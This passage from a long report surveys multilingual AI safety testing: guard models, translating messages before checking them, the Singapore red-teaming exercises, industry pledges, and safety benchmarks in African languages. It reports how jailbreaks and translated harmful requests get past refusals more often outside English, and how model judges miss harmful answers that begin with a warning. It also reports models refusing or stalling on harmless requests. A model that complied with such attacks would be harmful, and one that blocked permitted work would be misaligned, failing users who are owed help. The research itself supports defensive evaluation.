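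Demirkiran and Ernstberger work at Kontext, a security company, so they have some interest in finding weaknesses. They registered their hypothesis in advance for the first three languages and released all 489,000 verdicts, which makes the result easier to check. The evidence on low-resource languages comes only from Swahili and Amharic, which they added later and which nobody on the team reads. Amharic is the only language tested with a non-Latin script, so its larger shifts could come from the script as well as from scarce data.

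### Training guards in more languages

PolyGuard's lead over Llama Guard 4 suggests that guards trained on several languages do better on multilingual tests. The main expense is good examples in each language. The training itself takes little computing power. For example, Astroware trained the larger HaloGuard in 31 hours on two high-end chips.

*CREST* (2025) covers 100 languages but trains a guard on only 13 of them. It groups the languages by similarity, picks one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and uses translated examples in those languages for training. For the other 87, the guard relies on cross-lingual transfer. This method can reach languages that have no safety data, but the figure of 100 mostly describes the design rather than the guard's accuracy in any one language.

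*BabelSafe* extracts rules from official documents in 13 language settings, then generates harmful and harmless requests directly in each language instead of translating them. On requests disguised as professional enquiries, its guard's F1 varied little across languages, from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese. This was an easy test, because the requests came from the same rules and templates as the training data, and none of the languages is low-resource. The guard also accepts written rules while it is running, which is more useful for a small team. On rules kept out of training, supplying the relevant rule raised average F1 from 0.61 to 0.75. The Tanzanian service could write its own rules about local medicines without training anything, though it would have to check that the guard applies them correctly to Swahili.

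All this evidence concerns guards that classify text. The four specialized agent guards in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study were trained on English data, and multilingual training for such guards is still only an idea. The same method of matched examples should work for agent guards. Developers could take steps labelled safe or unsafe, translate the user's request in each, and keep the correct verdict.

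### Translating the input first

A team can also translate each message into English and give the translation to an English guard. The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities. They tested toxicity classifiers, which do a simpler job than guard models, on human-labelled posts in 17 languages.

Translating the text into English and using an English classifier beat classifying the original text in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar posts in that language. When such a classifier existed, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Both comparisons use the best combination for each language, chosen after seeing the results, so a team choosing in advance should expect somewhat worse performance.

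For these classifiers, the gain was larger in well-resourced languages, where translation is better, so the method could widen the gap it is meant to close. But when a small Llama model judged the posts, translating them first improved its accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. Guard models are usually language models too, so the Llama result may be more relevant to them. Nobody has tested the method on agent guards, though Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest it as a remedy for over-blocking.

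Refusals to translate were a problem here too, as they were in the Hindi data project described earlier. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested, but sometimes made detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

Even a fluent translation loses some meaning. Slurs often have no English equivalent, and people mix languages or misspell words on purpose. Small translation errors matter more for agents, because the guard has to compare an action with exactly what the user asked for. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had models check their 58 Amharic instructions by translating them back, and four needed repair. In one, "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner", and in others "highest-rated" had become something like "highly rated". None of the 58 Swahili instructions needed repair, which is encouraging for the Tanzanian team.

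*Translate, then Detect* compares accuracy, not speed or price. Text length still gives a rough idea of the delay, because a language model writes one token at a time. Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 4 allows at most ten tokens for a verdict, whereas HaloGuard's translated requests had a median of 51 tokens and a maximum of 553. Translating a typical request would therefore take at least five times as many steps as judging it. The service could hide much of this delay by having the main model start its answer during the check and withholding it until the verdict arrives. Checking the answers as well would take longer, since they tend to be much longer than the questions.

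Translating short messages probably costs little. Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent about $1,460 on 489,000 verdicts, or 0.3 cents each, even though their guards had to read an agent's whole history every time. For an agent, the team would need to translate the request only once, however many steps the agent takes. A health service should give privacy more weight than price, because an outside translation service would receive every patient's message.

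The two remedies can also work together. Suppose a multilingual guard catches 70% of harmful Swahili messages and an English guard reading translations catches 80%, and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either guard flags the message | 94% | 19% |
| Block only if both flag it | 56% | 1% |

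Real guards make some of the same mistakes, so the first rule would catch less than 94% of harmful messages and the second would block more than 1% of harmless ones. The Tanzanian team could use the first rule for questions about weapons, which its patients have little reason to ask. It could use the second for questions about medicines, so that the parent with the open bottle gets an answer.

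## Testing by native speakers: the Singapore exercises and the New Delhi commitments

Before the Tanzanian team can choose between such rules, someone has to send the system harmful and harmless messages in Swahili and judge the replies. One person seldom has all the knowledge this takes. Testers must write as local users do, with slang and mixed languages, and know which harms matter locally, like the toxic products in the Hausa study. For a question about a dangerous dose, someone has to know enough medicine to tell whether the answer could hurt a patient. Graders must read the language well enough to notice when a reply begins with a polite refusal but then gives instructions anyway.

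Two exercises led from Singapore brought such people together, and grading turned out to be a weak point of both.

### Local experts look for stereotypes

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, ran the first exercise in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organizes tests of AI systems. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came to Singapore from nine Asian countries. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

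They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, a model for South-East Asian languages. Each country's team had three of the four, under code names. They were looking for cultural stereotypes, so the results say more about harm to ordinary users than about misuse. The exercise went roughly as follows:

1. In online workshops, the specialists described biases in their own countries and voted on which mattered most. They started from the categories of an American bias test, to which the Indian participants added caste.
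2. Testers chatted with the models as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks, in English and in their own languages. They flagged answers they considered biased and gave a reason.
3. Annotators with half a day's training accepted or rejected each flag.
4. Analysts looked for patterns in the accepted answers.

The workshops found biases that an imported test would probably miss. Vietnamese participants worried about prejudice against the young, whereas Western tests of age bias mostly cover prejudice against the old. Some of the flagged answers also require local knowledge to understand. One model wrote a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matches local stereotypes. In a Thai conversation, the model repeated a tester's false and insulting definition of an idiom about people who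 have grown shrewd with experience, and a grader reading a translation would have had no reason to object.

In the in-person round, testers flagged 2,209 answers and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The online round added 1,887 accepted answers, for a total of 3,222. In the in-person round, 86.1% of the accepted answers came after a single message. Testers earned three points for succeeding with one message and only one point for succeeding with three, so this percentage doesn't show that the models failed unusually quickly.

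### What the success rates measure

IMDA reports a higher success rate in the regional languages than in English. It takes this as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias may work less well outside English.

| In-person round | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by testers | 829 | 1,380 |
| Flags accepted by annotators | 408 | 927 |
| Success rate | 49.2% | 67.2% |

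These rates measure how often an annotator agreed with a tester that an answer was biased. They leave out every answer that testers didn't flag, so they don't show how often the models gave biased answers. IMDA staff graded the English answers, while an annotator from each country graded the ones in regional languages. If the local annotators accepted testers' complaints more readily, the regional rate would be higher even if the models were equally biased in English and the regional languages.

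The breakdown by category gives this explanation some support. The gap between English and regional languages was 8 points for race, religion and ethnicity, but 33 points for country-specific biases such as caste. Staff in Singapore may have missed things in an English answer about caste that an Indian annotator would have noticed. Weaker safeguards could produce the same pattern, so the figures don't establish the cause.

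Testers could also reuse their English prompts in their own language, which gave them a head start in the regional round. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result, and that different models received different prompts. It also notes that some prompts forced a model to choose between two groups. A model that always picked the first group mentioned would look prejudiced.

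A fairer comparison would send the same requests in both languages and have the same bilingual people grade all the answers.

### The same requests in ten languages

The joint government tests, mentioned earlier for their results in Swahili and Japanese, did use the same requests in every language. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led this work up to February 2025, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that they tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

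The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The partners used people and translation software to produce more than 6,000 translated prompts, which native speakers checked. The Cantonese and Farsi sets were smaller and had no jailbreaks, the hardest category, so their overall scores aren't comparable with those for the other languages.

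Human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. For both models, every other language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. English wasn't always the safest language, since on privacy it scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The later retest of 61 configurations showed a similar pattern.

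The models often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and some Swahili prompts also got English replies. An English reply may be safe, but a patient who reads only Swahili can't use it.

### Where people and the model judge disagreed

A third model judged every answer, and people then graded the same answers. The share of cases in which they disagreed varied widely by language:

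| Language | Human and model grades differ |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

Not all of these disagreements matter equally. The French graders agreed with the judge on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of cases, and disagreed more often about whether it counted as a refusal. If a judge calls a safe answer "not a refusal", nobody gets hurt. Accepting a harmful answer is much worse, and the Japanese results show how often that happened. They cover 400 answers from each model to prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property:

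| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Acceptable answers the judge wrongly rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable answers, or 53%. Anyone who relied on it would have thought Model 1 was twice as safe as it was, and Model 2 nearly three times as safe. Because the judge missed a different share of each model's unacceptable answers, no single correction would have fixed both figures.

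In all languages, disagreement was most common when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often took the warning as sufficient. It also had trouble with indirect refusals, which are common in languages where a flat "no" is rude. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It also gave different verdicts on the English and Farsi versions of a story about illegal ammunition, in which the hero had a Western name in English and an Afghan name in Farsi.

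Local law can also change the right verdict. The Cantonese grader worked in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had already expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation was harmless there.

Human grades are also imperfect. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes one reviewer gave a different grade on a second reading. The Japanese graders could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided. This may have pulled their grades towards the judge's, in which case the true disagreement would be even larger. The low figure for Swahili is therefore somewhat doubtful. The Kenyan team described clear refusals that the judge failed to recognize, and most languages had few graders to check one another's work.

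These results affect how the Tanzanian team should use the nurse who reads its flagged answers. If a judge misses half the harmful answers, reading only the flagged ones leaves the misses undiscovered. The nurse should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed:

estimated harmful answers = harmful answers among those flagged + (harmful share of the sample × number of answers passed)

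Suppose the judge flags 40 of 1,000 Swahili answers, and the nurse agrees with all 40. The nurse then reads 100 of the other 960 and finds 5 that are harmful. The estimated total is 40 + (0.05 × 960) = 88 harmful answers, so the unsafe response rate is about 9%, not the judge's 4%. With a sample of 100, the true rate could be between about 6% and 15%, all of which is above the judge's figure.

### Why safeguards against jailbreaks scored worst

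Many of the 251 jailbreak prompts gave the model a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and then tried to make it break the rule. Results outside English were poor and varied between the models. In the Japanese institute's own analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

The Korean team compared each Korean answer with its English counterpart. In 127 pairs, the answers differed in a way that changed the result. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these pairs and only in English in the other 29. Unlike a conditional bypass rate, this count includes cases where translation made the model safer. Another 19 apparent failures in Korean came from differences in grading, often because a grader applied a grading question too rigidly.

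For languages other than English, the organizers point to models missing malicious intent, failing to prioritize the safer of two conflicting instructions, and struggling with prompts that mix languages. These points describe the failures more than they explain them. The most plausible underlying cause is that developers had trained models against such attacks mostly in English, and the organizers recommend more of this training in other languages.

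The test's design probably lowered the scores as well. A deployer normally puts its rules in a separate system prompt, which a model can be trained to prioritize over a user's message. This test put the rules and the attack in the same message, so the model had to distinguish the rules from the attack. That was true in English too, so it can't explain the whole language gap, but it could have widened the gap if the models were worse at making this distinction in Japanese or Korean. The roughly 50% scores in Swahili, Japanese and Korean may also be lower than a well-built assistant would get.

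The type of attack mattered even more than the language. In French, the models gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of attacks of one type and only about 20% of another. Sometimes they passed because they hadn't understood the task. One model failed to decode a hidden question, so it never reached the part it was supposed to refuse.

### Later exercises

A third joint test covered AI agents. According to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, the institutes tested for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and wanted to work towards a common approach to multilingual testing. Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to follow a series of actions as well as read the final answer.

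IMDA's own challenge also moved from chat to applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second round in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Testing for leaks is closer to the Tanzanian team's situation than testing for stereotypes, because the team's assistant may have access to patient records. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official warned that safeguards that look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch language or script, or use regional slang.

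Swahili was the only African language in the joint language test, and IMDA's first challenge included none. A separate study did red-teaming in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits. On 19 February its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. One concerns data on how people use AI, and the other is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

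Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that the second pledge concerns the "effectiveness" of AI systems in different languages, cultures and practical settings. Companies and governments are to work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Companies keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

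The word "effectiveness" is so broad that a company could test whether its model answers questions correctly in Swahili, publish good scores and reasonably say it had kept the pledge, without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's Global-MMLU scores, described at the start, come from this kind of question-answering test.

The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, gives the fullest list of signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four Indian developers, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. A shorter list in TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Models from xAI and DeepSeek were among the weakest in English in the retest, and Alibaba's open Qwen models did badly in Swahili.

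Companies are supposed to publish their usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group mentions no such deadline for the language tests. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme.

There are some signs of follow-up. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, three organizations active in India. Anthropic's September system card, described earlier, reports tests of refusals in several languages, none of them low-resource. It's hard to tell whether the pledge influenced these tests, since Anthropic may have already planned them.

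Reactions to the pledges were mixed. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that the official outcome left out many of the risks people discussed at the summit.

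The most detailed assessment comes from four civil society researchers. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the language pledge a "massive step forward" but fear that it could become a box-checking exercise. They make several demands that the pledge doesn't clearly meet:

- People outside the companies should run tests at arm's length, and companies should protect good-faith researchers from legal threats.
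- Companies should regularly publish detailed results, including those of their internal tests.
- Local experts and future users should help design the tests, and developers should tell them afterwards what changed.
- Tests should match the setting in which people will use the system.

To illustrate the last demand, they point out that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian patients ask. They also describe Samiksha, an Indian test suite that its makers designed with community health workers, who knew which terms patients use and how long an answer they want. The Tanzanian team could ask its own nurses for the same help without needing permission from any AI company.

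### Advice from the companies' own association

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on multilingual testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and serious cyber risks. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the brief represents the views of companies whose own models would be tested. It also draws on their experience, and some of its recommendations go beyond their usual practice.

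Because nobody can test thousands of languages thoroughly, the Forum suggests three tiers:

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety standard and targeted research |

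This is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but it gives the least attention to languages in which many models refuse least reliably. The Forum partly corrects for this by proposing wider coverage for jailbreak tests, since an attacker can use any language. That would help protect the public from attackers, but it would do less for a Swahili speaker who gets bad advice about a medicine, because no attack is involved. It's also unclear what priority Swahili would get, since its many speakers would raise its priority, its scarce data would lower it, and the Forum doesn't assign weights to the criteria.

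The brief warns companies not to rely solely on machine-translated English tests, model judges that nobody has validated in the language, or a single overall score. Translated tests miss local harms. They may also be easier than they look, because a model trained on the English questions may recognize them in translation. The Japanese grading results show why each judge needs validation.

The Forum also wants results reported separately by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much the graders disagreed. Anthropic's combined figure for seven languages, published two months later, does not meet that standard, although the card's test covered more ordinary harms than the brief does.

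The hardest problem for these dangerous subjects is finding testers and graders who have native fluency and also know the subject, for example enough biology to tell real help from plausible nonsense. A team can split the work between a linguist and a biologist, but then someone has to translate the answer for the biologist, and the translation may hide an error or introduce one. Export controls may stop a company from showing the questions to an expert in another country. Dangerous details could also leak through any translator, translation service or grading platform.

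Even a correct grade doesn't measure how much the model helped. The Forum recommends comparing the model's help with what a person could find without it, which requires a separate baseline for each language. An answer in Swahili might add more than the same answer in English if little of the material is on the web in Swahili, unless the person can read it in English.

Finally, the Forum advises testing the model and the finished product separately. If a harmful answer gets through in Swahili, a developer needs to know whether to retrain the model, repair the filter around it, or do both.

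### Legal duties to test by language

A law that required testing in particular languages would make voluntary pledges less important. The closest requirement is Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, under which providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models) must evaluate them and conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't mention languages, but it calls for methods that reflect the state of the art. Researchers have been publishing attacks that use translated requests since 2023, so a regulator could argue that English-only testing no longer meets that standard.

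Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the law in other ways. European regulators would also have most reason to insist on European languages, so a stricter reading of the law might help speakers of Greek or Latvian a lot but speakers of Swahili very little.

### What local testing and disclosure can repair

Native speakers find faults that translated tests miss, such as the twisted Thai idiom, and they catch the judge's mistakes. They are also expensive, and IMDA found annotation the hardest part of its challenge. Suitable people were difficult to find and train, they struggled to finish on time, and many disliked having to label borderline answers as either harmful or not. IMDA plans to turn the results into automated tests, which would be much cheaper to repeat. Fluent speakers would still have to check the judge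 and add new examples as slang and local controversies change.

The cheapest good arrangement is probably to have local people write the requests and grade a sample, and have a model judge grade the rest. Governments whose people speak the same language could share the cost. The Kenyan graders' work is already useful in Tanzania, though Tanzanian usage and medical practice may differ. The organizers have released the test sets, so nobody would need to translate the same 699 prompts into Swahili again.

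Testing alone doesn't make a model safer. Disclosing the results gives the developer a reason to fix the model, if buyers can act on them. The organizers of the joint test withheld the result most useful to buyers. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 differed widely in Swahili, but the organizers called them only Model A and Model B, so a health service choosing between them couldn't tell which one to avoid. Anonymity may have made the exercise easier to organize, and its purpose was more to improve testing methods than to rank models.

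The main argument against publishing results by language is that they would show attackers which languages have the weakest defenses. This is a fair concern for weapons and serious cyberattacks, and the Forum's proposal to publish methods and overall results but keep the questions private makes sense. A developer could also give the figures for each language to a government institute in confidence and publish them once it has fixed the worst faults. For stereotypes, bad medical advice and ordinary refusals, secrecy protects very little, because an attacker can find a weak language in minutes by translating a few requests. A patient, however, has no practical way to discover that an assistant is less careful in Swahili.

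The Tanzanian team has some leverage before it signs a contract. It can ask each supplier what its rates of unsafe responses and over-blocking are in Swahili, how many requests each rate is based on, and whether a Swahili speaker checked the grades. A supplier that can't answer probably hasn't tested in Swahili.

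## African languages: guidance and defenses side by side

In 2026 researchers, many of them African, published safety tests in more than a dozen African languages. A team whose supplier has no safety figures for Swahili can now look for them in this research. Researchers can also use the tests to compare guidance and defenses in the same languages, to see whether defenses are weak because guidance is missing.

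### The readiness report and its four categories

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, asked which African languages researchers should include first in future safety benchmarks. All four authors belong to Masakhane, a research community for African language technology. They judged languages by four criteria:

- how much text exists, mainly in large web collections
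- how well current models handle the language, above all in translation
- how many people speak it
- whether any country where people speak it has a national AI policy

| Category | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Tswana, West Central Oromo |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Kikuyu |
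| Foundational support needed | The rest, about 2,000 | Tigré, Wolaytta |

The bottom category contains every language missing from FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences, except Nigerian Pidgin. The report makes this exception partly because Nigerian Pidgin has so many speakers.

Text is scarce even for the African languages at the top. FineWeb2, a web collection used to train multilingual models, holds more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English. African languages together make up less than 0.5% of it, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. If the collection included English, the African share would be even smaller.

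"Ready" here means that researchers have enough to work with to build a safety benchmark, not that models are safe in the language or even use it reliably. Northern and Southern Sotho are both in the top category, yet Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4o often failed in Sotho or switched to English.

The policy criterion is the weakest of the four because it does little to separate the languages. Azime and colleagues reasonably treat a national AI policy as a sign that a country may supervise AI and invest in local skills. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one, but 41 of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200 (72%) met the criterion, since one policy counts for every language in a country. Ethiopia's policy, for example, counts equally for Amharic, which is fully ready, and for Tigrinya and Nuer, which are only emerging.

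A pass can mean little. For example, Swahili could pass because people use it in Rwanda, one of the twelve countries, even though Rwanda's policy has no force in Tanzania. Tanzania and Uganda are not among the twelve, and Kenya was still drafting its policy. A policy may also omit language and safety testing. Most people who answered the report's survey didn't know whether their country had an AI strategy. A better sign of readiness would be whether anyone in the country already tests AI systems in the language.

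### Guard models and rules for local settings

A guard model that can read a deployer's own rules might make up for some of this, because local people could tell it what counts as harm. *UbuntuGuard* is a benchmark for such guards in ten African languages. Its makers built it in four steps:

1. They took questions from a Google-led project in which 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and religious leaders, wrote questions that a chatbot might handle badly.
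2. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how an assistant in that country should behave.
3. Two other models wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them.
4. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages, and the researchers discarded any pair in which either part scored below 70 for translation quality.

Local experts supplied the questions, but a model wrote the rules. The quality filter removed the most material from the languages where translation is worst. It kept all 435 Swahili test pairs, but only 144 of 317 in Yoruba, 98 of 388 in Igbo and none of 261 in Tumbuka.

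The table shows seven of the 15 models tested, with F1 out of 100.

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
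| Llama-3.3-70B (general model) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The researchers made the conversations in pairs, so about half of them break a rule. A guard that flagged every conversation would have perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67. With everything in an African language, CultureGuard only matched that score, and Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 fell below it. But these four guards work from fixed categories of harm, so a test of local rules is difficult for them in any language. The drop of 18 to 22 points in the three strongest models is more telling, because they can follow written rules and did so almost perfectly in English.

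Eleven of the 15 models scored higher when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. If the Tanzanian team writes its own rules about local medicines, it should therefore try giving them to the guard in English and keep a Swahili version for its staff. Poor machine translation of the rules may explain part of the difference, but the Swahili translations were good, so the team might find a smaller difference.

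Verdicts were also more accurate in Swahili than in the other languages. With everything translated, about 24% of verdicts across a selection of the models were wrong in Swahili, compared with 32% in Zulu and 44% in Nyanja, although Nyanja had only 39 test cases.

### Harmful, safe or simply lost

Tests of a chat model's own refusals must also distinguish real safety from the poor understanding described earlier. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* dealt with this by having native speakers grade understanding separately from harm. The researchers sent six models 400 harmful requests in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. They adapted 172 from English test sets and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian matters, such as election rumours and ethnic stereotypes. Two native speakers per language graded a sample of 120 answers from each model.

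| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

The six models gave harmful answers an average of 26% of the time in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. The Yoruba average is lower partly because Qwen3-32B understood almost nothing in Yoruba and so gave almost no harmful answers. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the Yoruba requests, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all of the Yoruba requests and still refused more than half.

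The grades for understanding also have problems. The graders marked GPT-4o Mini as understanding only 50% of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the graders seem to have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand, although they credited Gemini with understanding requests it refused. This matters less in Yoruba, where every model except Gemini refused almost no requests. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers in Yoruba also outnumbered the requests it was graded as understanding. It sometimes repeated a request word for word, which can produce an abusive answer even if the model didn't understand the request.

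Other tests also found models that seemed safe but answered poorly. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa before any extra safety training, but a model judge rated 96% of those refusals as low quality. The tested model was also unhelpful with 74% of harmless requests. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), long conversations in Xhosa and Zulu produced fewer harmful answers but more gibberish than those in English.

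In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, some of them much newer, in English and seven African languages. They used GPT-4.1 to classify each answer as harmful, refused or off-target. The average refusal rate was 78% in English and 63% in the African languages. Useless, off-target answers accounted for nearly all of the difference, rising from 6% to 20%, while harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%.

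Those useless answers can turn harmful as models improve. On Amharic requests about local matters, Grok 3 was off-target 50% of the time and harmful 13% of the time. The newer Grok 4.3 was off-target less often (27%) but harmful more often (18%), although its harmful rate fell in most of the other languages.

However, misunderstanding can't explain everything. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports how often four closed commercial models agreed to use a retrieval tool. The rate was about 95% for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for harmful requests it rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo. These models could follow a request in Igbo, but they were much worse at recognizing when they should decline.

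The strongest recent models may have closed most of the gap. In *AfriGuard*, a model judge scored how well models handled safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and in English translation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another OpenAI model and may have favored Luna, but such bias is unlikely to explain Luna's lead of more than 60 points over Llama in the African languages.

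### Local subjects matter even in English

Akinode and colleagues also separated the effect of language from the effect of subject. They had people translate 100 standard English requests faithfully, then adapted the same requests to African settings, with local institutions and place names, and translated those too. Averaging their results for nine models gives:

| Language | Translated: harmful | Translated: off-target | Adapted: harmful | Adapted: off-target |
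|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6% | 2% | 17% | 7% |
| Swahili | 9% | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Amharic | 11% | 7% | 18% | 22% |
| Yoruba | 22% | 16% | 25% | 22% |

Moving the requests to an African setting tripled the rate of harmful answers in English, and in Swahili and Amharic it made more difference than translation did. When the subject was local, models gave harmful answers hardly more often in those two languages than in English, although they still misunderstood more often. A Tanzanian team that tested only in English but asked about Tanzanian clinics and medicines would therefore find some faults that a translated American test misses. The adapted requests contain more detail than the originals, so not all of the increase comes from culture. The judge is also less reliable outside Swahili. It agreed with native speakers on 80% of Swahili answers, 61% of Yoruba ones and 57% of Amharic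 ones.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* makes a similar comparison inside the models. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them as people in their communities would put them. The researchers measured how much of the English refusal signal survived in small open models:

retained signal = (English direction · other language's direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100%

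The two directions are the ones described earlier, but not scaled to length 1. The result is 100% if they are identical and 0% if they are unrelated. A negative result means harmful requests in the other language point away from refusal.

Swahili in Llama retained 27% with both literal and local wording. The other eleven combinations of language and model in the main results ranged from about −8% to 9%. Literal and local versions of a request produced nearly the same direction, so most of the loss appeared with the change of language alone. This doesn't contradict Akinode and colleagues, because the local versions here kept the same harmful intent and mainly changed the wording, while theirs added new people, places and institutions.

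The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and that Amharic text breaks into so many tokens that this alone may distort the measurements. A low score also shows only that the harm signal doesn't line up with the English one, and the signal may still separate harmful from harmless requests. In the study of refusal thresholds described earlier, a direction pooled from ten languages did so in Swahili and Amharic.

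### Guidance in the same languages

Neither OWASP nor NIST lists a translation of its main AI guidance into Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Yoruba. Other publishers, such as a ministry in Addis Ababa or a university in Ibadan, may have issued advice in these languages.

Many African professionals are better served because they work in English, French, Portuguese or Arabic. OWASP's 2025 list is available in Portuguese, ANSSI wrote its recommendations in French, and NIST's framework is available in Arabic. All the OWASP and NIST documents are available in English.

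The next table shows guidance and defenses side by side. The last column compares each language with English on the same test. Hindi and Arabic share one test, and Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba share another, so rows can be compared only within those two groups.

| Language | Guidance | Guard models that cover it | Measured failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | All OWASP and NIST documents | Nearly all | Baseline for the other rows |
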